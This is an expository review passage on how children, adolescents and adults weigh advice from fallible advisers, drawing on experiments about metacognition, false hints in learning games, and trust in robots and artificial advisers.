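### Children and teenagers with a fallible adviser

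Children show some ability to judge their own answers very early. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* summarises earlier work in which three- to five-year-olds were more certain of accurate memories than of inaccurate ones. But children under eight were generally overconfident, and ten-year-olds matched their confidence to their accuracy better than eight-year-olds did.

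Moses‐Payne, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *I know better! Emerging metacognition allows adolescents to ignore false advice*, tested whether this ability affects how young people use advice. They recruited 107 pupils from London schools, mostly in socially diverse and disadvantaged areas. Thirty were aged 8–9, 41 were 12–13 and 36 were 16–17, and the three groups had similar IQ scores.

The pupils played a computer game set in a spaceship. In each round they saw 68 aliens of two colours for three quarters of a second, judged which colour had more aliens, and rated their confidence on a slider from "total guess" to "totally certain". After 30 practice rounds with feedback, they played 80 rounds without it. In half of these, a "space advisor" named a colour after they answered, and they could change their answer.

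The game became harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after a mistake. This kept every age group at about 70% correct (70.4%, 70.3% and 70.0%), so children were not being compared with teenagers who got more answers right. The adviser was also right on a random 70% of trials. The experimenters told pupils that the adviser should be right most of the time but was "only human" and could make mistakes.

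These are the conditions of the 100-question example, so pupils could gain from the advice only by telling helpful advice from misleading advice. Moses‐Payne and colleagues measured this ability as the share of helpful advice a pupil followed minus the share of misleading advice they followed, or *h* − *m* in the earlier notation.

The 8–9-year-olds followed advice more than either older group did, and they followed helpful and misleading advice about equally. The older groups followed helpful advice more often than misleading advice. The 8–9-year-olds and the 12–13-year-olds differed by about half a standard deviation on this measure. The two older groups did not differ significantly.

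Metacognitive efficiency was similarly higher at 12–13 than at 8–9 and almost the same at 12–13 as at 16–17. But on average, the 12–13-year-olds were about half a standard deviation more confident than both the younger and the older pupils, without being more accurate. Boys were also more confident than girls of the same accuracy. Under the switching rule, overconfidence should make 12–13-year-olds keep too many of their own answers, but they followed advice about as much as the 16–17-year-olds did.

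Moses-Payne and colleagues then tested whether efficiency explained the link between age and the use of advice. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. Once they accounted for efficiency, age no longer significantly predicted how well pupils told good advice from bad, and the researchers concluded that efficiency fully explained the age difference.

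These results do not show that efficiency fully explains the effect of age. The estimated effect of age fell from 0.21 to 0.15 when the analysis included efficiency, so efficiency accounted for a bit less than a third of it. The remaining effect was not significant in a sample of this size, but that does not mean it was zero. Moses‐Payne and colleagues note that detecting mediation often takes much larger samples, and they did not choose their sample size with this analysis in mind. They also tested each pupil at only one age, so they could not see whether children became better at using advice after their efficiency improved.

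The rest of the evidence is also fairly weak. Each pupil received advice in 40 rounds and would have disagreed with it in about 17, roughly eight with helpful advice and eight with misleading advice. One different decision would therefore change a pupil's share for either kind of advice by about 12 percentage points. The groups were too small to detect differences of half a standard deviation reliably, and several age differences only just reached significance. The 8–9-year-olds and the 16–17-year-olds did not differ significantly in telling good advice from bad, even though the younger group had clearly lower efficiency.

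Moses‐Payne and colleagues suggest that the children may instead have behaved this way because they thought the adviser was very reliable, while teenagers thought it was helpful but fallible. A child who believes the adviser is right 95% of the time should follow it even when she is 90% sure of her own answer, however well she judges her own accuracy. The experimenters did not ask pupils how accurate they thought the adviser was.

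It is also uncertain how far the result applies to chatbots, because the adviser was supposedly a person and the pupils were judging what they saw rather than what they knew. Moses‐Payne and colleagues cite research in which adults who judged their own perception well were not much better than others at judging their own memory, so a thirteen-year-old who can tell when she has miscounted aliens may not notice when she has misremembered a date.

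### From the teens into adulthood

Moses‐Payne and colleagues did not test adults, so their results can't show whether 16-year-olds judge their own answers as well as adults do. In *The development of metacognitive ability in adolescence* (2013), Weil, Fleming and colleagues tested 28 adolescents aged 11 to 17 and 28 adults aged 19 to 41 on a similar task, without advice. Participants saw two brief displays of striped patches, said which display contained a patch that stood out, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The difficulty adjusted to keep everyone at about 71% correct.

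Their measure can be read as roughly the chance that a person gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence is unrelated to accuracy, and participants scored between 0.60 and 0.80. The measure was not metacognitive efficiency, but because everyone had about the same accuracy, ability at the task should not distort the comparison much.

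Scores rose with age among the adolescents, with a correlation of 0.38, and did not change significantly with age among the adults. The oldest teenagers did best, and the adolescents as a group did slightly better than the adults. The rise among adolescents does not quite fit the London experiment, where efficiency levelled off by 12–13, but the two studies may not conflict, because with 28 adolescents the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0 and 0.66. Only Weil and colleagues compared teenagers with adults, and their results suggest that by the late teens people judge their own perceptual decisions at least as well as adults do.

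The studies disagree about how average confidence changes with age. Weil and colleagues found that it rose through the teenage years and fell during adulthood, while Moses‐Payne and colleagues found that it peaked at ages 12–13 and describe earlier results as mixed.

Efficiency also seems to change little later in life. In *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition*, researchers tested groups of 50 people spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 83 on memory and perception. Metacognitive efficiency was stable across the age range, but average confidence fell with age, although performance did not. By the switching rule, an older adult who underestimates her own answers will switch to an adviser's more often than she should, even if she knows which of her answers are weakest. This may be one reason older adults sometimes take more advice than younger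 ones.

### How teenagers and adults respond to uncertainty

Rating one's confidence accurately is only useful if one acts on it. Hofmans and van den Bos (2025), in *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty*, compared how 64 adolescents aged 12 to 18 (mean 16.4) and 68 adults aged 22 to 45 (mean 24.8) acted on their confidence. Most of the adults were in their early twenties.

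In a study by Hofmans and van den Bos, participants estimated what percentage of the mushrooms in a forest were blue. They first saw a sample of either 5 or 45 mushrooms from five nearby fields. They gave an estimate, saw the estimate of an earlier participant who had reported low, medium or high confidence, and could then revise their own. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the other person's estimate, a measure also known as the weight of advice.

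On average, adults moved 39% of the way toward the advice and adolescents 36%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups took more advice when they had seen only 5 mushrooms and when the other person was more confident. But sample size made less difference to the adolescents, who took less advice than the adults after seeing 5 mushrooms and about the same amount after seeing 45.

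Participants' confidence ratings during practice fit this. After seeing 5 mushrooms, adolescents were more confident than adults, with average ratings of 1.99 and 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 3. After 45 mushrooms, adolescents and adults were about equally confident, at 2.20 and 2.28.

Hofmans and van den Bos interpret this as a sign that adolescents are still learning to weigh evidence by its reliability. That interpretation is harder to support because participants' first estimates were about as far from the truth after 5 mushrooms as after 45, perhaps because 45 mushrooms went by too quickly to count. The adults adjusted their confidence to the amount of evidence, as the instructions suggested they should, but judged by accuracy alone, the adolescents had little reason to change theirs as much. The relationship between confidence and accuracy was also equally weak in the two groups.

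The experiment can't show which group was better at rejecting bad advice either, because participants saw little advice that pointed the wrong way. Where possible, the experimenters chose an estimate that pointed toward the true answer.

In a second task about half an hour later, the same people estimated the number of animals on a screen and could revise their answer after seeing someone else's. This time there was no information about how sure anyone was, and adolescents moved 38% of the way towards the other person's answer, compared with 31% for adults. Taken separately, the mushroom task and this one would lead to opposite conclusions about whether teenagers are more easily influenced than adults.

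Hofmans and van den Bos suggest that adults may be warier of advice when nothing indicates how good it is, or that the complicated mushroom task may have led adolescents to fall back on their own estimates. For most users, asking a chatbot is probably more like the animal task, because its answers often come without any useful indication of how likely they are to be right. But the second adviser was another person, and nobody knows whether the age difference would be the same with a machine.

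Teenagers may also have more to be uncertain about. In *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence*, a study of choices between money now and more money later, people who were less certain of their own preferences moved further towards other people's choices. Uncertainty declined with age, and this statistically accounted for the decline in susceptibility. Ciranka and van den Bos (2025), in *Internal uncertainty impacts social information use in risky choice across adolescence*, also linked people's uncertainty to their use of others' choices, in a lottery experiment with 166 people aged 10 to 26. If uncertainty explains much of teenagers' conformity, some of that conformity is a reasonable response to not knowing.

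### Artificial advisers

Researchers have also tested the link between confidence and advice with artificial advisers, though only in adults. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, asked 89 people, whose average age was in the mid-twenties, to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. Each worked with seven artificial advisers, some more or less accurate than the participant, some more or less confident, and some with more or less informative confidence ratings. A computer model calculated the best possible use of each piece of advice.

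In the first of two experiments, participants learned about the advisers only by seeing the correct answer after each trial. Their average accuracy rose from 42% to 51% after they saw the advice. When the adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than they were, their accuracy rose by 16 points but was still 12 points below the model's. They gave too little weight to the adviser's answer and far too little to its confidence in that particular answer. They also shifted their answers further towards those of advisers that expressed more confidence overall, even when those advisers were no more accurate. This could be a problem with a chatbot that sounds equally sure of everything.

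In the second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants how accurate and confident they and the adviser were. The adults still combined these figures poorly and made the same errors, so lack of information wasn't the main cause. But some people used advice much better than others, and how well they used it was related to how closely their confidence matched their accuracy. This supports the idea that self-knowledge matters for using artificial advisers.

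Better self-knowledge may reduce under-reliance on advice but not over-reliance. In *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), adults predicted people's incomes with help from an AI. They made more errors when their confidence did not match whether their answer was right. A further experiment brought participants' confidence closer to their accuracy. Under-reliance on the AI fell and overall performance improved, but over-reliance did not fall.

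The switching rule suggests a possible reason. If most people start out overconfident, correcting this lowers their confidence and makes them switch to the adviser more often. They then reject good advice less often but are no better protected against bad advice. Warning the overconfident 12–13-year-olds in London that they were less accurate than they thought might have had the same result. AI advice can also change people's confidence. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), adults became more confident in both themselves and the AI after receiving its advice.

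The other number in the rule, the adviser's reliability, is just as easy to get wrong. Participants in Zonca and colleagues' study could learn it because they saw the correct answer after every trial, but a teenager who asks a chatbot for help with an essay may never find out which of its answers were wrong.

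## Learning from experience that advice is wrong

People can learn how good advice is by following it and seeing what happens. A driver whose satnav sends her down the same jammed street every morning soon has enough evidence to ignore it. But what people hear beforehand can change how they interpret the evidence. Instruction bias is the tendency to keep preferring a recommended option after experience shows that it is poor. In a 2015 experiment, adults showed this bias much more strongly than children or teenagers did.

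### A false hint

Johannes Decker, Catherine Hartley and colleagues ran the experiment with 30 children aged 6 to 12, 31 adolescents aged 13 to 17 and 26 adults aged 18 to 34, all from the New York area. Players helped a mouse look for cheese by choosing between two coloured mouseholes. The six holes always appeared in the same three pairs during learning, and each hole had its own fixed chance of hiding cheese.

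| Pair | Better hole | Worse hole |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% |
| Second | 70% | 30% |
| Third | 70% | 30%, with a false hint |

Before the game, players read an on-screen message, with no source named, that the worse hole in the third pair had "a good chance of containing cheese". They then took a short quiz to check that they remembered which hole this was.

Players saw each pair 60 times. They had two and a half seconds to choose, and after every choice they saw either a happy mouse with cheese or a sad mouse without any. Players of all ages began by following the hint and gradually switched to the better hole. Adolescents improved fastest.

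Participants then took a test with no time limit and no feedback, in which every hole was paired with every other hole. The most revealing pairing was the hinted hole against the worse hole of the second pair. Both had produced cheese 30% of the time, so someone who had learned only from those results would have no reason to prefer either. Adults picked the hinted hole 81.4% of the time, children 60.8% and adolescents 53.8%. The adolescents' figure did not differ significantly from 50%, and the children's fell just short of a significant difference.

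Decker and colleagues also calculated a broader bias score by comparing how people chose when the hinted hole and its unhinted equal were each paired with the 80% hole and the 20% hole. Believing the hint should make someone choose worse against the 80% hole and better against the 20% hole. On a scale from −1 to 1, adults scored about 0.18 higher than either younger group. The correlation between age and this score was only 0.25, so age accounted for about 6% of the variation between people, and many adults must have resisted the hint better than many children did.

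The adult result is fairly robust. In *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018) gave 103 young adults a similar game with symbols instead of mouseholes, and falsely told them that one poor symbol was the best. After 240 rounds with feedback, a typical participant still chose that symbol over an equally poor one about 83% of the time.

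In the mouse game, adults learned more from the cheese overall than adolescents and children did, but they learned less accurately about the one hole that somebody had recommended. Among the holes with no hint, adults chose the better one about 78% of the time in the test, adolescents about 66% and children about 61%.

### How a hint can distort learning

Psychologists describe this kind of learning with a simple model. A person keeps a running value for each hole, which is roughly their estimate of the chance of finding cheese there. After each choice, they compare the outcome (1 for cheese, 0 for none) with that value. The difference is the surprise, and the value moves by a fraction of it called the learning rate:

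new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and someone values a hole at 0.5. If they find cheese, the surprise is 0.5 and the value rises to 0.55. If they find none, it falls to 0.45. Over many choices, the value of a hole that contains cheese 30% of the time will hover around 0.3.

A hint could affect this process in two ways, both of which the review *Developmental Changes in Learning* describes. It could raise the starting value, so that a person who has heard good things about a hole begins at 0.8, say. Experience would then gradually wear the effect away. Or it could change how the person learns from each outcome, which would have a lasting effect. To represent this second possibility, Decker and colleagues used a version of the model with a bias factor. For the hinted hole only, it multiplies good news by the factor and divides bad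 news by it:

- after cheese: new value = old value + learning rate × factor × (1 − old value)
- after no cheese: new value = old value − learning rate × old value / factor

With a factor of 2, a find raises the value from 0.5 to 0.6, while a disappointment lowers it only to 0.475, so it takes about four disappointments to cancel one find.

The value settles where the average push upwards equals the average push downwards. The hinted hole has cheese 30% of the time, so if its value is *V*:

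0.3 × 2 × (1 − V) = 0.7 × V / 2

The learning rate appears on both sides and cancels out, leaving 0.6 − 0.6*V* = 0.35*V*, so *V* is 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. Someone with this bias could try the hole hundreds of times and still rate it as though it paid out 63% of the time. More experience does not help, because the bias is in how the person learns.

In general, the factor multiplies the odds by its square. The true odds of cheese are 3 to 7, and a factor of 2 turns them into 12 to 7, the same probability of 0.63. A factor of about 2.33 would raise the hinted hole to 0.70, equal to the better hole beside it. Anyone with a larger factor would end up permanently preferring the worse hole.

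When Decker and colleagues fitted this model to people's choices in the test, the median bias factor was 3.31 for adults, 1.44 for adolescents and 1.42 for children. The formula turns these into settled values of 0.82, 0.47 and 0.46. After a penalty for its extra complexity, the model with the bias factor fitted adults' choices better than the model without it, but fitted the two younger groups' choices worse.

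The factor for adults is hard to take literally. A learner who valued the hinted hole at 0.82 would keep choosing it over a hole worth 0.70, yet adults gradually moved to the better hole during the game. Tardiff and colleagues tested another explanation, in which people learn accurate values but add a fixed bonus to the recommended option when choosing. This model fitted their participants' behaviour best. If it is right, adults may learn that an option is poor and still be biased towards it.

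If a hint distorts what people learn, showing them a tally of the outcomes may help, because they wouldn't have to rely on their own running impression. If the hint affects only their choices, they may already know what the tally would show.

### Less bias or more noise

People do not always choose the option they value most. They misremember, lose concentration, or try something else to see what happens. The model includes a second number for this, the sensitivity, which measures how closely choices follow values:

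chance of choosing option 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−sensitivity × (value 1 − value 2)))

At a sensitivity of 0, people choose between the options at random. As sensitivity rises, they more consistently pick the option they value more. Low sensitivity can hide a bias, because a person who believes a false hint but makes half their choices at random will seem to barely believe it.

In the mouse game, sensitivity rose with age. The table shows what would have happened if the hint had distorted learning equally in all three groups, with each valuing the hinted hole at 0.63 and an equally good hole without a hint at 0.30. The sensitivities are the median estimates from the model with the bias factor.

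| Age group | Sensitivity | Predicted choice of hinted hole | Actual choice of hinted hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, 6–12 | 1.32 | 61% | 60.8% |
| Adolescents, 13–17 | 2.89 | 72% | 53.8% |
| Adults, 18–34 | 4.55 | 82% | 81.4% |

Equal bias combined with noisier choices would therefore be enough to produce the difference between children and adults. It would not explain the results for adolescents, who chose the hinted hole much less often than predicted. But the model without the bias factor, which fitted the adolescents slightly better, estimated their sensitivity at 1.25 instead of 2.89. With that estimate, the prediction falls to 60%, within the margin of error of the actual result. The same choices can be explained by low bias with moderate noise or by moderate bias with high noise.

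Noise is still unlikely to be the whole explanation for adolescents, because choosing at random can raise someone's success rate on the hinted pair to 50% but no higher. Adolescents moved to the better hole faster than anyone else, although the age differences in this part of the game narrowly missed significance.

Chierchia, Soukupová and colleagues (2022), in *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence*, faced the same problem in a game without any advice. They asked 77 people aged 11 to 32, nearly all of them female, to choose repeatedly between pairs of symbols that won or lost them points. People of all ages learned more from outcomes that confirmed their choices than from outcomes that counted against them. The size of this bias had no detectable relationship with age, but older participants' choices were much less noisy. The study's simulations also showed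 that bias and noise are often alternative explanations for the same behaviour.

One way around the problem is to ask people for estimates instead of choices. *Effects of advice on experienced-based learning in adolescents and adults* (Jepma, Schaaf and colleagues, 2021) used this method with Dutch school pupils aged 12 to 15 and adults aged 18 to 31. Participants saw a box of 100 coins, some real and some fake, and estimated how many were real. The computer drew one coin, showed it and put it back, and they estimated again. They saw 16 draws from each of ten boxes. They had no influence over the draws, so trying out different options could not affect what they learned.

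For four of the boxes, participants saw advice that supposedly came from someone their own age who had already done the task. The advice was correct for two boxes. The other two boxes were half real coins, but the advice put the number of real coins at 31–40 or 61–70. If advice biases learning, someone told that a box has many real coins should raise their estimate a lot after seeing a real coin and lower it only a little after seeing a fake one.

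Neither age group did this. Advice shifted first estimates by about the same amount in both groups, and made both slower to change their minds over the first few draws, whatever those draws showed. The wrong advice affected adolescents for longer than adults. Jepma and colleagues suggest this was because adolescents learned more slowly in general. A further analysis suggested that the effect of wrong advice shrank between early adolescence and about 18, but not after that.

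Jepma and colleagues tentatively conclude that much of the age difference in earlier experiments came from younger people's more exploratory choices. Their experiment has two weaknesses. First, the wrong advice was only 10 to 20 coins out, and most people start by guessing about 50, so there was little false belief to correct. Advice that was further out, such as 75 for a box with 25 real coins, might have revealed a bias. Second, the analysis left out 49 of 120 adolescents and 8 of 88 adults because they often lowered their estimates after a real coin and raised them after a fake one. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely. Including these people did not change how the effect of advice differed by age, but it is still concerning that two fifths of the adolescents were not learning from the draws in the expected way.

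Both results may also be right. Jepma and colleagues point out that people may become biased only when they learn from their own choices, perhaps because they want to justify having followed the advice, whereas participants in their task had nothing to justify. The researchers propose testing the same people on matched versions of both tasks, which would help to settle this.

### Whose advice it is

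The hint in the mouse game came from no particular person, so several of the same researchers changed the game to test whether the source matters. In *Consider the Source*, Lourenco, Decker and colleagues (2015) gave 20 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and 25 adults aged 18 to 30 four pairs of treasure chests, with false advice about two of the pairs. One piece of false advice came with a photograph and a message from someone about the participant's own age. The other came from an older adult, whom participants guessed to be about 43. Both advisers were presented as earlier players and were the same sex as the participant.

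Adolescents and adults both showed a small lasting bias towards the older adult's chest (0.08 on the same scale from −1 to 1) and none towards the peer's, although the researchers had expected teenagers to follow their peer. The two age groups did not differ in either respect. When the two sources were combined, the advice had no reliable effect even on adults.

Participants did not seem to know they were favouring the older adviser. On the first trial of each hinted pair, about three quarters of them followed the advice, with no clear preference for either source. Afterwards, 35 of the 40 people who answered questions about the advice said they had come to doubt both advisers. This fits Tardiff and colleagues' idea that a recommendation can influence people's choices even after they stop believing it.

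Lourenco and colleagues suggest that the adults in their study may have been less biased than those in the mouse game because they had more to follow: four pairs and two false hints, rather than three pairs and one hint. If holding on to an instruction takes mental effort, a heavier load would weaken its influence.

How the researchers selected participants may explain more. They excluded seven people, five of them adolescents, whose test results were no better than chance. The remaining adolescents learned from experience as well as the adults did. If noisy choices were hiding some of the younger groups' bias in the mouse game, the age gap should narrow when the groups learn equally well, and it did. However, with groups of only 20 and 25 people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an age difference only if the true difference was more than four fifths of a standard deviation.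 The difference in bias scores in the mouse game was about three fifths, so the second experiment could easily have missed a difference of that size.

### When the advice is good

All the advice so far was wrong, except for two pieces in the coin task that made people's estimates more accurate. People who ignore wrong advice have an advantage. In *The computational basis of following advice in adolescents*, Rodriguez Buritica, Heekeren and van den Bos (2019) gave people good advice. They tested 73 people in Berlin: children aged 8 to 10, adolescents aged 13 to 15 and adults aged 18 to 22. Each made 210 choices among four decks of cards, two of which earned an average of 10 points a card and two 2.5. Beforehand, participants saw a recommendation for one of the good decks, supposedly from someone their own age.

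On the first choice, every adolescent took the recommended deck, compared with about 85% of children and adults. Adults then mostly stayed with it. Adolescents gradually moved towards the other good deck, which nobody had mentioned, and by the end they chose the two about equally often. Children also tried other decks, but picked the bad ones too often to benefit.

Rodriguez Buritica and colleagues' model separated three influences. Advice raised the starting value of the recommended deck most in adolescents. It also added a lasting bonus to every card from that deck, and the size of this bonus did not differ with age. Finally, choices became less exploratory with age. Adolescents therefore appeared more open to influence than adults at first, because they expected more of the advice, but less open later, because they were quicker to try something else.

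Because the two good decks paid equally, moving between them did not affect earnings, and adolescents and adults earned about the same. The researchers therefore simulated how each group would do with other payoffs. If the unmentioned deck had paid 12.5 points, adolescents would have earned slightly more than adults by exploring. If it had paid 7.5, both younger groups would have earned fewer points by exploring. The same habit may lead people both to resist wrong advice and to stray from right advice. The experiments with false hints could detect only the resistance to wrong advice.

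To learn that advice is wrong, people also have to learn from bad outcomes, and the evidence on how this changes with age is mixed. Children in the card game reacted more strongly to losses than the older groups did. That need not mean they learned more, because abandoning a good deck after one bad card is an overreaction. In *Action initiation and punishment learning differ from childhood to adolescence*, a study of 742 people aged 9 to 18 in 11 countries, learning from punishment sped up with age while learning from reward stayed the same. But in *Valence biases in reinforcement learning shift across adolescence and modulate subsequent memory* (2022), which tested people aged 8 to 27, adolescents gave more weight to disappointing outcomes than either children or adults did. These estimates depend heavily on the task, so no single one is a sound basis for a claim about teenagers and bad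 advice.

In all four experiments with advice, people of every age used the advice at the start, and adolescents never kept choosing a recommended option for longer than adults did. Decker and colleagues found that adults were left with a larger bias, but the other experiments mostly did not. The best-supported explanation for this difference is that younger people's choices are noisier and more exploratory, which makes them look less biased when they choose but not when they estimate. The experiments also differed in how many things participants had to keep track of and in who gave the advice. Adults in the mouse game may really have distorted what they learned more than adolescents did, but one experiment with 26 adults is weak evidence for this.

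### From hints to machines

None of these experiments used advice from a machine. The message in the mouse game came closest, because it appeared on a screen with no person behind it and gave no reasons for its claim. Much automated advice takes this form, such as a "recommended" label in an online shop or the highlighted route on a map. Rodriguez Buritica and colleagues mention a 2016 experiment in which people's use of good advice did not depend on whether it came from a human or a machine. They also list advice from a computer as untested in adolescents. The older adviser's advantage in the treasure-chest game suggests that young people's response to automated advice may depend on whether they see a machine as more like an expert or more like another player.

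Players tested a single hint about a mousehole up to 60 times. A student using a chatbot hears a different claim each time and rarely tests the same one twice, so she needs to learn how reliable the chatbot is. If the bias factor also applied to that kind of learning, a factor of 2 would make an aid that is right 88% of the time seem right about 97% of the time. But Skitka's flight experiment is some evidence that it doesn't. Undergraduates underestimated how often the monitoring aid was right, even though they had seen it succeed repeatedly. The bias may distort what people learn about a recommended option but not what they learn about the adviser.

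An automated aid can also change, as when an update makes a reliable app worse. Chierchia and colleagues' game included a pair of symbols whose payoffs swapped halfway through without warning. Older participants had learned the original payoffs better, and they made more mistakes than younger ones in the first three rounds after the swap. They then recovered faster and outperformed the younger participants again. If the same holds for advice, adults would be slower to notice that a trusted app had got worse, but only briefly, provided they could see its mistakes.

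The biggest obstacle to applying these results is that players in the mouse game saw the outcome of every choice within a second, while people who follow automated advice often see the outcome late or never. The learning model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose someone with no bias and a learning rate of 0.05, which is close to the estimates for adults in the mouse game, starts out valuing a source's recommendation at 0.9 when it really succeeds 30% of the time. An alternative that works 70% of the time will look better once that value falls below 0.7. This takes eight tries on average if they see every outcome, and 80 if they see only one in ten.

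A child with a much higher learning rate, such as the 0.29 that Decker and colleagues estimated, could reach the same point after a single visible failure, but would be just as quick to give up on good advice after one unlucky error. Without feedback, neither would learn anything.

This may help to explain why children seem resistant to advice in one experiment and compliant in another. In the spaceship game that Moses‐Payne and colleagues ran, 8–9-year-olds followed advice more than teenagers did, and players did not find out during the main rounds whether the adviser had been right. In the mouse game, which gave feedback after every choice, children of about the same age ended up less influenced by a false hint than adults. The two games differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the model, in which people act on their first expectations until they have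 seen enough outcomes to correct them. The card game gives some reason to think that adolescents start with especially high expectations of advice, at least when it comes from someone their own age. When feedback is scarce, age differences in reliance may therefore depend more on what people expect of a source before they use it than on how they learn from mistakes.

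## Judging the source: people, robots and websites

People usually form expectations of an adviser before they have seen how often it is right, based on how sure it sounds, what it looks like, and whether it is a person or a machine. Later they can also use its record of accuracy. Children use some of these cues before they start school, but neither children nor adults always use them well.

### Past accuracy

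Selective trust means preferring sources that have been accurate over sources that have not. In a typical experiment, a child watches two speakers name familiar objects. One names them correctly and the other makes mistakes, such as calling a spoon a duck. The speakers then give different names to an object the child has never seen, and the child says which name is right. By about age four, children usually agree with the speaker who was right before.

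Young children also judge robots by their accuracy. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more* (Li and Yow, 2024), 120 children in Singapore, aged three to five, watched either a robot or an adult name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly. Across this age range, children accepted new words from an accurate robot about as readily as from an accurate adult. The older children distrusted an inaccurate robot and an inaccurate adult about equally, while the younger ones distrusted the adult less.

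A single mistake may not be enough to lower trust, even in adults. Guerrero, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues (2020), in *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?*, tested 57 seven-year-olds, 57 ten-year-olds and 57 undergraduates in Spain. Each question in a booklet had two possible answers, one beside a photograph of the participant's own science teacher and the other beside a picture of Google's home page. Participants first answered two hard questions, such as how many eyes a jellyfish has. The next question was an easy one about the sound dogs make, and one source answered it with a nonsense word. Two more hard questions followed.

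Nearly everyone rejected the nonsense word, but most participants trusted its source as much as before. The ten-year-olds even became more likely to choose the source that had just been wrong. This may be due to chance, because only 22 of the ten-year-olds had consistently preferred one source to begin with. Of the 11 whose favourite then made the mistake, 10 stayed with it.

Guerrero and colleagues suggest that people may excuse a mistake or take it for a joke. A source's nonsense word for barking is also weak evidence of whether it is right about jellyfish. Adults and ten-year-olds mildly preferred the teacher at first, choosing the teacher on roughly two thirds of the first two questions, while seven-year-olds had no clear preference. But in an earlier study that Guerrero and colleagues describe, adults preferred the Internet to a teacher for scientific and historical questions, and children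 aged five to eight had no preference. Neither adults nor children seem to have a fixed view about which source is better.

Hearing mistakes may affect how much children check claims more than it affects whom they believe. *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, 2024) reports two experiments with 122 children aged four to seven. The higher the share of false statements children had heard, the more evidence they looked at before judging a claim on a new subject. Most selective-trust experiments would miss this effect because they record only which source a child chooses.

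### Confidence and appearance

Children can use a speaker's confidence to decide whom to believe from about the age of five. In *Children begin weighing confidence in others' opinions by age 8, study suggests*, Dolan (2025) describes a study in which Carolyn Baer of Trent University and two colleagues had 92 children aged 5 to 10 play a detective game. Two witnesses each named a culprit from a line-up of four monsters, which differed in features such as the number of spots on their stomachs. When the witnesses disagreed and one sounded surer, children of all ages tended to believe that one. When both sounded equally sure, children of about eight and over often chose a monster in between, such as one with six spots if the witnesses had said four and eight. Younger children did not favour the one in between.

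Baer points out that children would need to adjust for a person's history of overconfidence. A five-year-old who has not learned to do this might believe a fluent machine over a parent who says "I think so, but let me check".

A machine's appearance also matters, but its effect changes with age. According to *Creepiness Creeps In*, children develop the "uncanny valley", an unease about robots that seem almost human, as their ideas about robots' minds change. Younger children are also more likely to think that a robot has feelings or can think for itself.

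Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed in the 1990s that people of all ages automatically apply social rules to computers, whatever they believe about them. In one of Nass's experiments, people rated a computer more favourably when they entered the rating on that computer than when they used a different one, as though they were being polite to it. If they are right, a group of robots should be able to exert peer pressure on adults as well as children.

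### Three robots and a wrong answer

Solomon Asch developed the standard test of peer pressure in 1951. He asked college students to say aloud which of three lines matched another in length. The other people in the room were secretly working for him, and on some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Students went along with them on 32% of those rounds, although about a quarter of students never did. Psychologists call this normative conformity, or agreeing with a group in order to be accepted. Informational conformity is using other people's answers as evidence when the right answer is unclear.

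In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated the test with three humanoid robots, each 58 cm tall. The robots sat round a table with the participant, answered first, and sometimes turned to look at the participant afterwards. They all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 rounds and the right one on the other six.

Of the 60 adults, aged 18 to 69, 20 took the test alone, 20 took it with three people who were in on the experiment, and 20 took it with the robots. Those tested with people made significantly more mistakes on the 12 misleading rounds than those tested alone, and 83% of their wrong answers matched the group's. Those tested with robots were about as accurate as those tested alone. A 2014 experiment with four robots of the same model also found that people swayed adults but robots did not.

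The children were 43 pupils aged seven to nine from a primary school near Plymouth, England. Twenty-one did the test alone and 22 with the robots. The published statistics imply that on the misleading rounds the children got about 87% of answers right alone and about 75% right with the robots. Of the wrong answers given with the robots, 74% matched the robots' choice. Each round had two wrong lines, so random mistakes would have matched about half the time. On the six rounds where the robots were right, children did no worse with them than alone, so the robots had not simply distracted them.

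The robots had a modest effect on the children. Over the 12 misleading rounds, children with robots made about three mistakes on average, compared with between one and two for children alone, so most answers were still right.

The comparison with adults is also less firm than the paper's title suggests. Vollmer and colleagues tested the two age groups in separate experiments and did not directly test whether the robots affected children more than adults. Twenty adults are too few to rule out a small effect, and adults might have responded differently to adult-sized robots. No children took the test with other children, because it is hard to recruit several who can act convincingly, so the experiment does not show whether robots sway children more or less than classmates do.

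### A partner that stops being right

In the line test, children followed machines more than adults did. Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*. In their study, 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults with an average age of 34 each played an online word game with a partner on video, either a robot or a young woman.

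In each of eight rounds, the participant saw a strange object and three made-up names. The partner suggested a name, the participant chose one, and a bell or buzzer marked the choice as right or wrong. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each mistake, some partners admitted it, some admitted it and apologised, and some boasted "ha ha I told you the wrong one".

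In the first round, about 61% of children and 81% of adults took the partner's suggestion. Guessing would have matched it a third of the time. Most people of all ages still followed the partner after its first mistake. By the last round, after three mistakes, 11% to 25% of children followed it, depending on the version of the game, compared with 32% to 46% of adults.

Flanagan and colleagues then compared how often each age group followed the partner in the first five rounds and in the last three. The rate fell by 33 percentage points among adults and by 45 among children aged six and seven, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The decline among four- and five-year-olds did not differ reliably from that of either group.

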